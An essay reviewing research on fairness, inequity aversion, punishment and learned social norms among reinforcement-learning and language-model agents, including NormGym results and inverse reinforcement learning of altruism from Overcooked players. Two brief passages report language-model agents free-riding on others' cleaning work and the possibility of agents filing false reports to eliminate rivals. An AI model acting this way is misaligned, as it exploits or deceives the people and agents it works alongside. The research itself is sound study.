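where u_i is the agent's average payoff so far, ū is the average across the group, c is the highest payoff possible in one step, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In one experiment, four agents shared a 5 by 5 grid with a single cell that paid 1 point per step to whoever stood on it. If the cell is always in use, ū is 0.25. With ε = 0.1, an agent with exactly the average then gets a reward of 2.5, and one with 50% more than the average gets about 0.42. If the agents share the cell equally but leave it empty half the time, the reward falls to 1.25. Equal poverty no longer looks like success.

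Selfish agents used the cell 96% of the time, but one of them took most of it. Agents with the new reward used it 90% of the time and shared it almost equally. Inequity-averse agents used it only 72% of the time and shared it much less evenly. Part of the improvement came from Jiang and Lu giving each agent several policies and a controller that switched between them. Without this structure, the agents still shared the cell well but used it only 57% of the time.

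The comparison with inequity aversion isn't quite fair. Jiang and Lu copied Hughes and colleagues' weights but wrote the formula so that it compares payoffs at a single step. Only one agent can use the cell at a time, so the other three receive a heavy envy penalty on every step, even if they have just had their turn. A running total would have reduced the penalty when agents took turns.

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) proposed that agents maximise the sum of the logarithms of everyone's long-run payoffs. This is equivalent to maximising the product of the payoffs, as in the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose a harvester could earn 100 while a cleaner earns 10, or both could earn 50. The plain sum is higher for the unequal outcome (110 against 100), but the product is higher for the equal one (2,500 against 1,000). The product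 also rises when everyone earns more, so it doesn't reward agents for being equally poor.

### Selfish partners and unequal agents

In Clean Up, guilt got the river cleaned only when all five agents had it, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". In the formula, guilt applies only to an agent that is ahead, so a guilty agent has no extra reason to clean if its selfish neighbours are eating more. If it cleans anyway, the selfish agents eat the apples and have no reason to change. A proposer with a strong guilt term can also meet a greedy partner, but its offer determines how the sum is split, whereas one guilty agent can't control who eats the apples in Clean Up.

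Comparing payoffs can also mislead when agents have different opportunities, because the fairness term then penalizes agents for a difference built into the game. *Fairness over Equality* tested this in Harvest with ten agents, half of which earned 0.5 points per apple and the other half 1.5. Low earners with inequity aversion were behind whatever they did, and they stopped moving. The high earners collected the remaining apples. With Social Value Orientation, low earners instead aimed their beams at high earners, because removing a richer agent for a while reduced the gap.

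The proposed remedy rescales each agent's running total so that 0 is the lowest it has reached so far and 1 is the highest. Agents then compare how well each is doing relative to its own past. In Harvest, this got both types of agent harvesting again and ended the targeted attacks. But an agent that has always been poor has a low maximum, so a small improvement could put it near 1, and its neighbours would then treat it as well off.

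### Seeing what others earn

Hughes and colleagues let every agent see every other agent's running total of rewards, and McKee, Wang and their colleagues made similar assumptions. Agents that belong to different owners might not share this information.

Agents that see only their own rewards can overlook how much those rewards depend on others' work. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), agents built on frontier language models played an open-ended version of Clean Up and kept notes. Each saw only its own apple rewards. They began by cleaning, but over successive trials more of them left the work to others, and some wrote that they could rely on the others' cleaning while they harvested. None of the models fully solved the dilemma.

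In *Fairness over Equality*, each agent learns how well its visible neighbours are doing, and those neighbours pass on the last estimates they heard about agents further away. This worked about as well as giving agents full information, but it depends on honest reports, because an agent that understated its earnings would attract less envy.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, agents estimate each other's rewards instead of being told them. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same model to the observations and actions of other agents. For example, an agent that has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1 can estimate that a neighbour also receives 1 when it eats an apple. The method still needs a lot of information, since each agent receives the others' observations and actions during training.

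In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that used these estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. They did best when they also estimated each agent's expected future earnings. Without that estimate, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it. This is good evidence that inequity aversion still works in Clean Up when agents use newer learning methods and can't see each other's rewards.

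In Commons Harvest, agents with the true rewards produced more, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent. The estimates were also least accurate there, partly because the large penalty for beam hits dominated what the model learned.

The method is most reliable when every agent has the same reward function. If a high earner from *Fairness over Equality* used the method to estimate a low earner's reward, it would count each of the low earner's apples as 1.5 points instead of 0.5. If both agents used the method, they would calculate equal rewards whenever they had eaten the same number of apples, even though the high earner had earned three times as much.

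## How do agents learn norms that others enforce?

Inequity-averse agents have to know or estimate what the others earn. A group can enforce a norm without that information by punishing particular actions. For example, agents can see that a neighbour never cleans the river, and punish it for that, without knowing how many apples it has collected.

An agent in a group that enforces norms has to learn to comply, by recognising and avoiding what the group punishes, and to enforce, by spotting and punishing offenders. Compliance is easier to explain, because punishment lowers the offender's reward. But punishing usually lowers the punisher's reward too, so it's less clear why a selfish agent would learn to do it.

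### Who pays for punishment?

Punishing a free rider can help the group but leave the punisher worse off. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to fine a free rider, who then behaves better, and that this is worth half a point to each of the other four members, including the punisher. The four gain 1 point overall, but the punisher loses half a point while the other three gain half a point each for doing nothing. A selfish agent would do better to leave the punishing to somebody else. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models in a similar game, calls this a second-order dilemma.

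The envious agents in Harvest had a reason to punish, because each fine reduced their envy. A responder who rejects a low offer may get a better one next time. An agent that punishes on behalf of a group and is rewarded only with its own payoff has neither reason to punish.

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that groups could also punish members who fail to punish offenders. He called this rule a metanorm, as *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) recounts. In the example above, punishing becomes worthwhile if a member who doesn't punish the free rider can expect to lose more than half a point. But whoever punishes that member also loses points, so members again have a reason not to punish.

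In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) tested whether reputation could solve the problem instead. Groups of five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. In direct punishment, the two players decided after each round whether to punish each other. In third-party punishment, agents that had not played in that round made the decision. Agents gained reputation by cooperating or punishing defectors, and lost it by defecting or punishing cooperators. In some versions, they could use these reputations to choose partners.

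Dasgupta and Musolesi tried two payment schemes, which differed only in what an agent got for punishing a defector:

| Target of the punishment | Change for the punisher | Change for the target | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator (both schemes) | −10 | −3 | −13 |
| Defector (first scheme) | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Defector (second scheme) | +2 | −3 | −1 |

Under the first scheme, the agents never learned to punish, and no version of the game led to lasting cooperation. The prospect of a better reputation and better partners didn't make up for the 3 points. Under the second scheme, every version led to cooperation.

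The agents still had to learn whom to punish. With direct punishment, they often punished cooperators at first, which discouraged cooperation. After about 140 of the 2,000 episodes, they began to learn that punishing defectors increased their own reward, and cooperation rose quickly at around episode 350. Third-party punishment led to somewhat more cooperation in the end, but direct punishment led to a higher total reward. Third-party punishers never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, and each such mistake reduces the group's reward by 13 times as much as punishing a defector does. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because agents could see reputations when deciding whether to cooperate only in the third-party version.

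Agents can also have a selfish reason to punish the innocent. In the simplest system that *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) examines, language-model agents compete for a limited total reward, and any agent reported by another is removed and earns nothing more. An agent can therefore easily get rid of a rival by making a false report.

### A pointless taboo

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) also rewarded agents for punishing offenders, and studied how agents learn to punish well. An early version appeared as *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). They call a rule silly when people enforce it even though breaking it does no direct harm, as with a rule about headwear.

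Eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, gather berries for 1,000 steps. The berries come in 24 colours, and each is normally worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, the berries it collects drop to 1 point each. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it has great difficulty working out which one caused the drop.

Köster and colleagues compared three versions of this world:

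- With no rules, agents can hit each other with a beam that costs the user 20 points and the target 35, so punishing never pays.
- With the important rule, an agent that eats a poisonous berry changes colour in the eyes of the others. Whoever hits a marked agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20, and the mark disappears.
- With the silly rule added, eating one particular harmless berry has the same consequences as eating the poisonous one.

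Agents can't see their own marks. They can learn what is taboo only from what happens to them after they eat it.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison in the version without rules. They did learn to avoid it in both versions with rules, because punishment followed the mistake much sooner than the poison took effect. By the end of training, groups with rules earned more in total than groups without them, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

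Adding the silly rule helped further. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods. In the fourth and fifth, groups with both taboos earned significantly more than groups with one. Their advantage in the sixth was smaller and wasn't significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. So the extra rule seems mainly to have made learning faster. In the later stages, agents with two taboos also ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, although there were twice as many to eat.

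#### Why practice matters

The agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at catching marked ones, and only after that started avoiding the taboo berries.

The payoffs help explain why enforcement is slow to develop. Hitting a marked agent gains 15 points and hitting an unmarked one loses 20, so an agent that can't tell them apart loses points on average by firing unless more than four in seven of its targets are marked. Far fewer are marked at the start, so the agent first learns not to fire at all. It then needs to meet enough marked agents to learn that hitting them earns points, and a second taboo increases their number.

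Köster and colleagues argue that skill at punishing carries over from one rule to another, but agents must learn to comply with each rule separately. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. Once agents can do this reliably, they quickly and consistently punish those that eat poisonous berries, which makes it easier to learn to avoid the berries.

Correlations across populations also support this explanation. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Among populations with both rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance.

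Köster and colleagues also took individual agents out of training and put each in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with both rules were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. This shows that the agents had learned different habits and weren't just reacting to differences in the other agents around them.

The explanation does not depend on the rule being pointless. Agents might get the same practice from a second poisonous berry with its own taboo, or from more of the first kind. The silly rule was also easy to obey because other berries were plentiful. If food were scarce, giving up a harmless berry would be a greater loss and could cancel the benefit.

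The important rule is also an unusual norm, because an agent that avoids the poison benefits mostly itself. Cleaning the river in Clean Up, by contrast, benefits everyone else. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that the berry world contains no social dilemma. The punishment helps agents discover what is already in their own interest.

### When nobody has written the rules

Köster and colleagues decided in advance which berries were taboo. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left the agents to develop their own norms. They assumed that every agent can see every sanction, but not what the others earn. Each agent learns as follows:

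1. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, all the agents receive a record of what the first agent saw and whether it fired.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that uses these records to predict whether the group would punish in a given situation.
3. An agent that fires when its classifier predicts punishment gets a bonus. An agent that fires when the classifier predicts no punishment gets a penalty, twice as large in the main experiments. Holding fire earns nothing either way.

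This intrinsic reward encourages the agent to punish whatever the group punishes, but doesn't specify what that should be. If agents happen to hit free riders a little more often than they hit other agents early in training, the classifiers learn this pattern and the reward makes such hits more common. The pattern is then clearer in the next batch of records. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

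They tested it in two worlds where agents must both agree on what work to do and do it. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents can replant patches with red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and none prefer blue. In a modified Clean Up, the river has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if the agents clean one kind more than the other. Agents change colour according to the work they last did, so free riders are easy to spot.

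Agents with the classifier and the bonus earned higher total rewards on average than ordinary learners in both worlds, even after subtracting the penalties for being punished. In the berry world, one colour came to cover more than half the field, and in Clean Up the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution. The agents chose different targets from ordinary learners, but they hit each other about as often in the berry world and more often in Clean Up, so the improvement didn't come from less fighting.

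#### Settling on blue

In some runs the berry groups made a poor choice and settled on blue, presumably because a few agents happened to plant it early and the others punished agents that didn't.

A rough calculation shows how good or bad this is. Suppose that each patch grows in proportion to its colour's share of the field, that agents eat whatever grows, and that an ordinary berry is worth 1. Leave out the cost of planting and punishing. The average reward, relative to a field of blue, is then:

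| Field | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each colour | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All red | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

A blue norm is more than twice as good as no norm, but it makes half the agents worse off than a red norm would, and nobody better off. It is also the only single-colour norm that gives everyone the same reward. The agents' rewards don't depend on equality, and chance events early in training could just as easily have led them to red, so an observer who measured equality might mistakenly credit the group with a sense of fairness.

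Once the group has settled on blue, an agent gains little by planting red, because the others may punish it and red grows slowly when only a few patches are red. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) connects norms among learning agents with the older idea of a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following a shared signal as long as the others do. Following the signal doesn't necessarily lead to the best outcome.

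#### Forgetting a successful norm

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps because, when training continued, total rewards in Clean Up rose quickly and then fell back. They couldn't establish why. One possibility is that once the norm has made free riding rare, the records contain few examples of free riders being punished, and the network forgets how the group treats them.

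Dasgupta and Musolesi saw something similar without a classifier. Under direct punishment with random partners, cooperation rose, then fell slightly late in training. Agents punished less when there were fewer defectors, which made defecting safer again.

The sanctions also worked better when they were public. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed did better than ordinary learners, but worse than agents with the full public record.

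### Paying for unpopular work

Sanctions can reward as well as punish. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), agents on a grid choose a role each round and learn which one earns the most reward. In one of the two games, they can hunt, forage, clean or guard the settlement. Cleaners and guards produce no food, but without them waste and raids can destroy what the others earn.

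After each round, agents give points to their neighbours or take points from them. A table sets the amount for each pair of roles, and every agent must follow it, so agents don't learn whether to punish. A separate search program alters the table at random and keeps a change if it raises the group's average payoff minus a small penalty for each rule.

Without sanctions, all the agents became foragers. Hunting earns more points, but only if enough neighbours hunt at the same time, so agents rarely discover this by chance. A hunter earns 6 points a round before any transfers, but waste can wipe out all of them if no agent nearby is cleaning. In a world with heavy waste, one search found two rules that solved both problems: hunters take 1.45 points from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner. A cleaner with eight hunters around it can then collect 4.8 points a round.

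Groups with evolved tables came closer to the best possible division of roles than groups of altruists, who tried to maximise their neighbours' payoffs. The search was less reliable in the other game, where herders share a pasture. With a charge of 0.2 per rule, it found a way to preserve the grass in only 4 of 30 runs in one version and 7 of 30 in another.

The search kept the payments to cleaners because they raised the average payoff, not because they look like fair compensation for unpleasant work. It would have kept an exploitative rule for the same reason. Yaman and colleagues note that when sanctioning is compulsory, the right table can lead learners to choose any behaviour.

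### Learning the rules as a newcomer

Agents in all these studies learn over millions of steps or hundreds of episodes. A person who joins a new workplace usually picks up its unwritten rules much faster, partly by watching what happens to others. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that everyone who sees or hears about a sanction learns from it, and that standard reinforcement learning has trouble explaining this.

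*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current systems learn norms that others enforce. A newcomer enters a gridworld such as a café, where scripted agents follow one of 50 arbitrary norms. A norm might forbid certain doors, require a zigzag queue or allow movement only on particular turns. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete a two-part task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, without breaking the norm. By design, the shortest route in each test breaks it.

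Most of the newcomers were language models. Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learners from scratch on each norm for a million steps. The success rates in familiar rooms were as follows:

| Newcomer | Completed the task without a violation |
|---|---|
| Best human result for each norm (25 of the norms) | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
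| Reinforcement learners (two types of network) | 8.0% and 12.7% |

The human figure uses the best performance on each norm, so a typical person would score lower. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90.7% of the time when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The reinforcement learners did even worse, succeeding only 2% of the time in unfamiliar rooms. One of them completed every task when violations and collisions carried no penalties, which suggests that it failed because it learned the penalties badly, not because the tasks were too hard.

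The language models learned mostly from their own violations. They learned less from seeing others sanctioned and almost nothing from seeing others act without being sanctioned. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that it had to keep its distance from agents of another group. It then saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without being sanctioned, and revised its belief only after it was sanctioned itself.

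The models could still distinguish a norm from a habit. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms.

### Is a norm that agents enforce a fair one?

In the berry world, agents avoid the harmless berry for the same reason that they avoid the poisonous one: eating either can get them hit. They could learn to avoid a valuable berry in the same way. If the chance of being hit is p, an agent does better to eat an ordinary berry worth 4 than a taboo berry worth v whenever

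$$v < 4 + 35p$$

With certain punishment, a taboo could keep agents away from berries worth nearly ten times as much as the ones they eat.

The same is true of rules about sharing. If onlookers heavily fine every proposer who offers less than half, a selfish proposer will learn to offer half. If they fine such offers only when the responder wears a red shirt, it will learn to offer half to responders in red shirts and as little as everyone else will accept. Nothing in its reward marks one rule as fairer than the other.

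Some norms in *NormGym* reserve doors or seats for agents with a particular shirt colour, and a newcomer passes the test by following the rule. This is a reasonable way to test whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar rule, but among people such a rule would often be discrimination. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

Dasgupta and Musolesi themselves draw the distinction between just and unjust punishment in their study. They label punishment of defectors as just and reward agents for it. If they rewarded agents for punishing cooperators instead, the same learning rule would favour that.

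People may learn many of their norms much as these agents do, through reinforcement. Köster and colleagues point out that people treat dress codes and food taboos as important and punish those who break them. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning plays a major part in how people acquire norms. In some of the experiments, adults rated faces or pieces of music and then found out whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) notes that the rules about punishing vary widely between societies, so people probably learn how to enforce norms as well.

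This is a good reply to the claim that agents can't learn real norms because they respond only to reward, but it applies less well to fairness. The experiments with faces and music concern matters of taste, where there may be no correct answer. People also object to norms that everyone around them enforces, often because they think the norms are unfair, and they sometimes suffer considerably for it.

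Vinitsky and colleagues' agents have no basis for such an objection. They treat an action as a violation only if the group has punished similar actions, and their only rewards are their own payoff and a bonus for punishing in line with the group. An agent that was also penalised for inequality would have some basis for objecting, and it might refuse to enforce an unequal norm if the penalty outweighed the bonus. Neither Vinitsky and colleagues nor Köster and colleagues tried combining the penalty with the bonus.

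## Can an agent learn a community's sense of fairness by watching it?

An agent can learn roughly how much a group of people shares by watching them, but the same behaviour usually fits several explanations of why they share. The agent learns through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. A second agent can then train on that reward using ordinary reinforcement learning.

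Learning fairness by watching a community is attractive mainly because nobody has to choose the weight on fairness in advance. Generosity differs between societies, so any weight a researcher sets by hand will suit some of them better than others.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. People don't behave optimally, though, and the set is large. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a version that allows for imperfect behaviour:

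1. Describe each situation with a list of features, such as whether the agent is holding an onion. The reward for a situation is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights θ are unknown.
2. Add up the features along each path ζ that a person could take. The totals are the path's feature counts, f_ζ, and the path's total reward is θ·f_ζ.
3. Assume that people take paths with a higher total reward exponentially more often:

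$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

4. Compare the average feature counts in the demonstrations, f̃, with the averages that the current weights predict, and move the weights in the direction of the difference:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\Big(\tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta\Big)$$

5. Repeat until the two averages match.

Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and η is the learning rate. One extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely, and paths with equal rewards are equally likely. The name comes from the principle of choosing, among the many distributions that match the demonstrated feature counts, the one with maximum entropy, which favours no path more than the match requires.

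For example, suppose that a cook holding an onion can either use it or give it away, and that the only feature is 1 for giving and 0 for using. The people in the demonstrations give away 16% of their onions. With a weight of 0, the model predicts 50%. The difference is −0.34, so training lowers the weight until it reaches about −1.66, where the model also predicts 16%. This weight combines everything that encourages or discourages giving, including lost time, concern for the other cook and hope of a favour in return.

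The method can predict behaviour well when the features are relevant. Ziebart and colleagues applied it to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features that described road type, turns and similar details. On 7,403 trips held out of training, the predicted route overlapped with the real one for 79% of the distance on average, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

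### Two unequal kitchens

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used this approach to teach agents how altruistic two groups of people were. Participants played a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks in neighbouring kitchens make onion soup. Each soup takes three onions and earns its cook 10 points. The left cook has onions close to the stove, while the right cook has to walk much further for them. The left cook can help by leaving an onion on a counter between the kitchens, called the cooperation bridge, but loses cooking time.

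Each participant played three 60-second rounds with a program that seemed to be another person. In Rounds 1 and 3 the participant had the easier kitchen, and the program called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In Round 2 they swapped sides, and the program helped a random half of the participants by leaving onions on the bridge but never helped the rest.

The 300 participants lived in the United States; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Oliveira and colleagues expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had described Latino culture in the US as more collectivist. In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

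This difference is statistically significant but small compared with the variation between individuals. The standard deviations, 0.21 and 0.28, are larger than the averages. Group membership accounts for only about 4% of the variation in sharing, as calculated from the reported test statistic. The difference was not significant after Round 1.

Recent experience also affected sharing. Participants who received help in Round 2 shared about twice as much in Round 3 as in Round 1, while those who received none shared about as much as before. One minute with a helpful partner therefore raised sharing by a factor at least as large as the gap between the two groups.

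The comparison has other weaknesses. Men shared more than women, and this gap was about twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino ones. The cultural difference remained when Oliveira and colleagues controlled for gender, but they trained each agent on its group's traces without adjusting for gender, so the "White" agent learned mostly from women. Participants were also paid a flat fee of around $2, so they lost points but no money by helping. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the cultural difference might change if helping reduced participants' pay.

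### From onions to rewards

Oliveira and colleagues cut the Round 1 recordings into 2,958 traces. Each trace begins when a participant picks up an onion and ends when they put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 traces, or 16%, end at the bridge. The researchers trained one reward function on the traces of White participants and another on those of Latino participants. For comparison, they trained two more, one only on traces that ended in sharing and the other only on traces that didn't.

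A small neural network replaced the weighted sum. It converts 18 numbers into a reward. Fourteen describe the cook's position and direction, and the other four indicate whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, and whether each cook is holding an onion. In each cycle, an agent learns to maximise the current reward, and the network then changes to reduce the difference between the situations the agent visits and those the people visited.

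Both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the pot. The Latino participants' function assigned more value than the other group's to an onion on the bridge and to the other cook holding an onion.

Researchers chose these features by hand, which limits what the agent could learn about fairness. Both scores were on the screen throughout, so a participant could have decided to help only while ahead. But the features don't include the scores, so the reward can't depend directly on who is winning, unlike in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The features also don't record whether the other cook has helped before, so the agent couldn't have learned to return favours even if its training data had included Round 3.

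Everyone in Round 1 had the easier kitchen and a partner who kept asking for help, and no round had equal kitchens. So we also can't tell from the data whether participants were making up for an unfair layout or just responding to a request. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards may implicitly capture fairness, but their experiment doesn't test this.

#### The sharing ratio

To compare the agents, Oliveira and colleagues calculated a sharing ratio:

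$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward per step on paths that end in sharing}}{\text{average reward per step on paths that end in cooking}}$$

They first rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1. The ratio was highest for the agent trained only on sharing, followed in order by the Latino, White and non-sharing agents. This is the order you would expect from the human data.

They then moved the onions, counters and players to make six new layouts. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, about the same number in one, and more in the other two. Without further training, the Latino agent had a higher ratio than the White agent in all six.

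Oliveira and colleagues treat a higher ratio as more altruistic behaviour, but the ratio compares learned reward values, not how often an agent shares. An agent can have a high ratio and still not share, because it maximises total reward rather than reward per step. Suppose sharing takes 4 steps at an average reward of 0.5 per step, and cooking takes 8 steps at 0.4. The ratio is 1.25, which appears to favour sharing, but the total reward is 2 for sharing and 3.2 for cooking. Ignoring what happens afterwards, the agent would cook. This problem particularly affects the new layouts because they change the number of steps.

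Each group also has only one reward function, so a small difference between the White and Latino agents could come from chance in the sample or in training. Comparing the ratio between two random halves of the same group would help show how large chance differences can be.

#### Keep or donate

Oliveira and colleagues also tested whether the learned values could guide an agent in a task very different from the cooking game. One agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer agent starts with 2. Both pay expenses of 1 or 2 units on every step. Every 6 to 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the other receives 2. On each of 100 steps, the first agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit.

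The agent gets a reward of 1 on each step that it has money, a reward of w on each step that the other agent has money, and a penalty of 1 when its own balance falls to zero. The researchers set w to the learned value of "other agent has onion" relative to "onions in pot", which was 0.08 for the White agent and 0.27 for the Latino agent. Both agents then learned the task by Q-learning, and the Latino agent donated more often.

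A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that a donated unit keeps the other agent out of poverty for one step, which is worth w. Let q be the chance that the donor will later spend a step at zero because it gave the unit away, which would cost it 2. Donating is then worthwhile if

$$q < \frac{w}{2}$$

The White agent should donate when the risk is below 4%, and the Latino agent when it is below 13.5%. This also fits the finding that both tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

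But the result follows almost entirely from the two values of w, and a researcher decided by hand that onions in the cooking game correspond to money in this one. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this. The test shows that an agent can use a learned value in a new task once someone has made that connection, but not that the agent can make the connection itself.

It's also unclear whether this was the right value to transfer. Each trace ends when the onion reaches the bridge, before the other cook can pick it up, so the value of "other agent has onion" must come from moments when the other cook was already holding one. It may have fetched that onion from its own store.

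Nobody has yet asked people from the two groups to play the donation task. If Latino participants didn't donate more than White ones, the agents would have generalised differently from the people they learned from. Oliveira and colleagues propose this experiment and accept that such a result would mean the AI was culturally misaligned.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even perfect data about people's behaviour wouldn't settle what they value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that complete information about someone's optimal behaviour doesn't identify their reward function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good and therefore optimal.

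The maximum-entropy method rules out the zero reward unless people choose every path equally often, but other ambiguities remain. Some are harmless. For example, adding the same amount to every path's reward doesn't change the probability of any path. Others concern people's motives.

Suppose a cook loses 1 point by giving away an onion and the neighbour gains 2. One cook cares about the neighbour and counts each of the neighbour's points as 0.75 of its own, so giving is worth −1 + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5. Another cook is selfish but expects a favour worth 2 points in return 75% of the time, so giving is also worth −1 + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5. If not giving is worth 0, the maximum-entropy formula predicts that both will give 62% of the time. An observer therefore couldn't tell the two cooks apart from these choices, however many it recorded.

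If the neighbour is about to leave and can't return the favour, the first cook still gives 62% of the time. For the second, giving is now worth −1, and the rate falls to 27%.

This matters for the donation task because the poorer agent there never gives anything back. If the participants in the cooking game shared because they hoped for a return, an agent that correctly learned their motive would donate little. The agents in the experiment would donate anyway, because their features don't represent expected favours and the hand-made mapping treats any motive for sharing as concern for others.

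Mistakes also make it hard to infer what people want from what they do. A participant who didn't notice the bridge, or was too busy to react within 60 seconds, looks the same in the data as one who didn't want to help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the link between people's preferences and their behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture fully, and works out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong.

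### Watching people with different partners

A wider range of situations can narrow down the possibilities. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. In their model, the full reward of agent i in a group of n is

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k$$

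where r_i is what the agent wants for itself and λ_i is its altruism. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own, and one with a negative λ prefers the others to do badly.

If you watch an agent with only one set of partners, you can't always separate the two parts. A cook who keeps passing onions to a neighbour might care about the neighbour, or might just like a clear counter. A cook who cares will stop passing onions to a new partner who has no use for them, but one who likes a clear counter will carry on.

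Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. If there is one more agent than a group needs, and an observer sees each agent in two groups whose other members behave differently enough, the observer can recover every agent's altruism exactly. The observer can also recover what each agent wants for itself, up to a constant. The proof assumes that the agents respond to each other in a particular, slightly random way and that the observer knows their behaviour completely.

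They also tested a practical method on limited data, in another kitchen based on *Overcooked*. Two of three simulated cooks worked at a time. One wanted to cook, one to deliver soup and one to do both, and all were selfish or slightly hostile. The method received 1,000 recordings, which came either from a single pair or from all three pairs. On the scale below, 1 is the error expected from random guessing:

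| | One pair | All three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in altruism | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Error in what each cook wants | 0.225 | 0.016 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one cook with an AI partner and set its altruism, λ, themselves. With the rewards inferred from all three pairs, the partner helped more as they raised λ, even though none of the recorded cooks had been helpful. With rewards that a rival method had learned from a single pair, raising λ brought no improvement and sometimes left the human cook's stand-in worse off, since an agent that is wrong about what its partner wants can hinder it by trying to help.

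These cooks were simulated, and their rewards had exactly the form the method assumes, so people's rewards would be harder to infer. The model gives each agent a fixed level of altruism towards everyone. The participants in Oliveira and colleagues' study don't fit this, because they shared more after someone had helped them. The model also assumes that agents know what their partners want.

Still, the result suggests how to improve the study of cultural groups. All the training data in that study came from people facing the same program in the same position. If some partners had needed no help and others couldn't return a favour, the recordings would have contained evidence about people's motives as well as their rates of sharing.

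### Is copying a group the same as learning its values?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes learning what somebody wants from coming to want it. A robot that watches someone in the morning may infer that they want coffee, but it shouldn't want coffee itself. The paper proposes giving the robot the fixed goal of maximising the person's reward, which it learns about from the person's behaviour.

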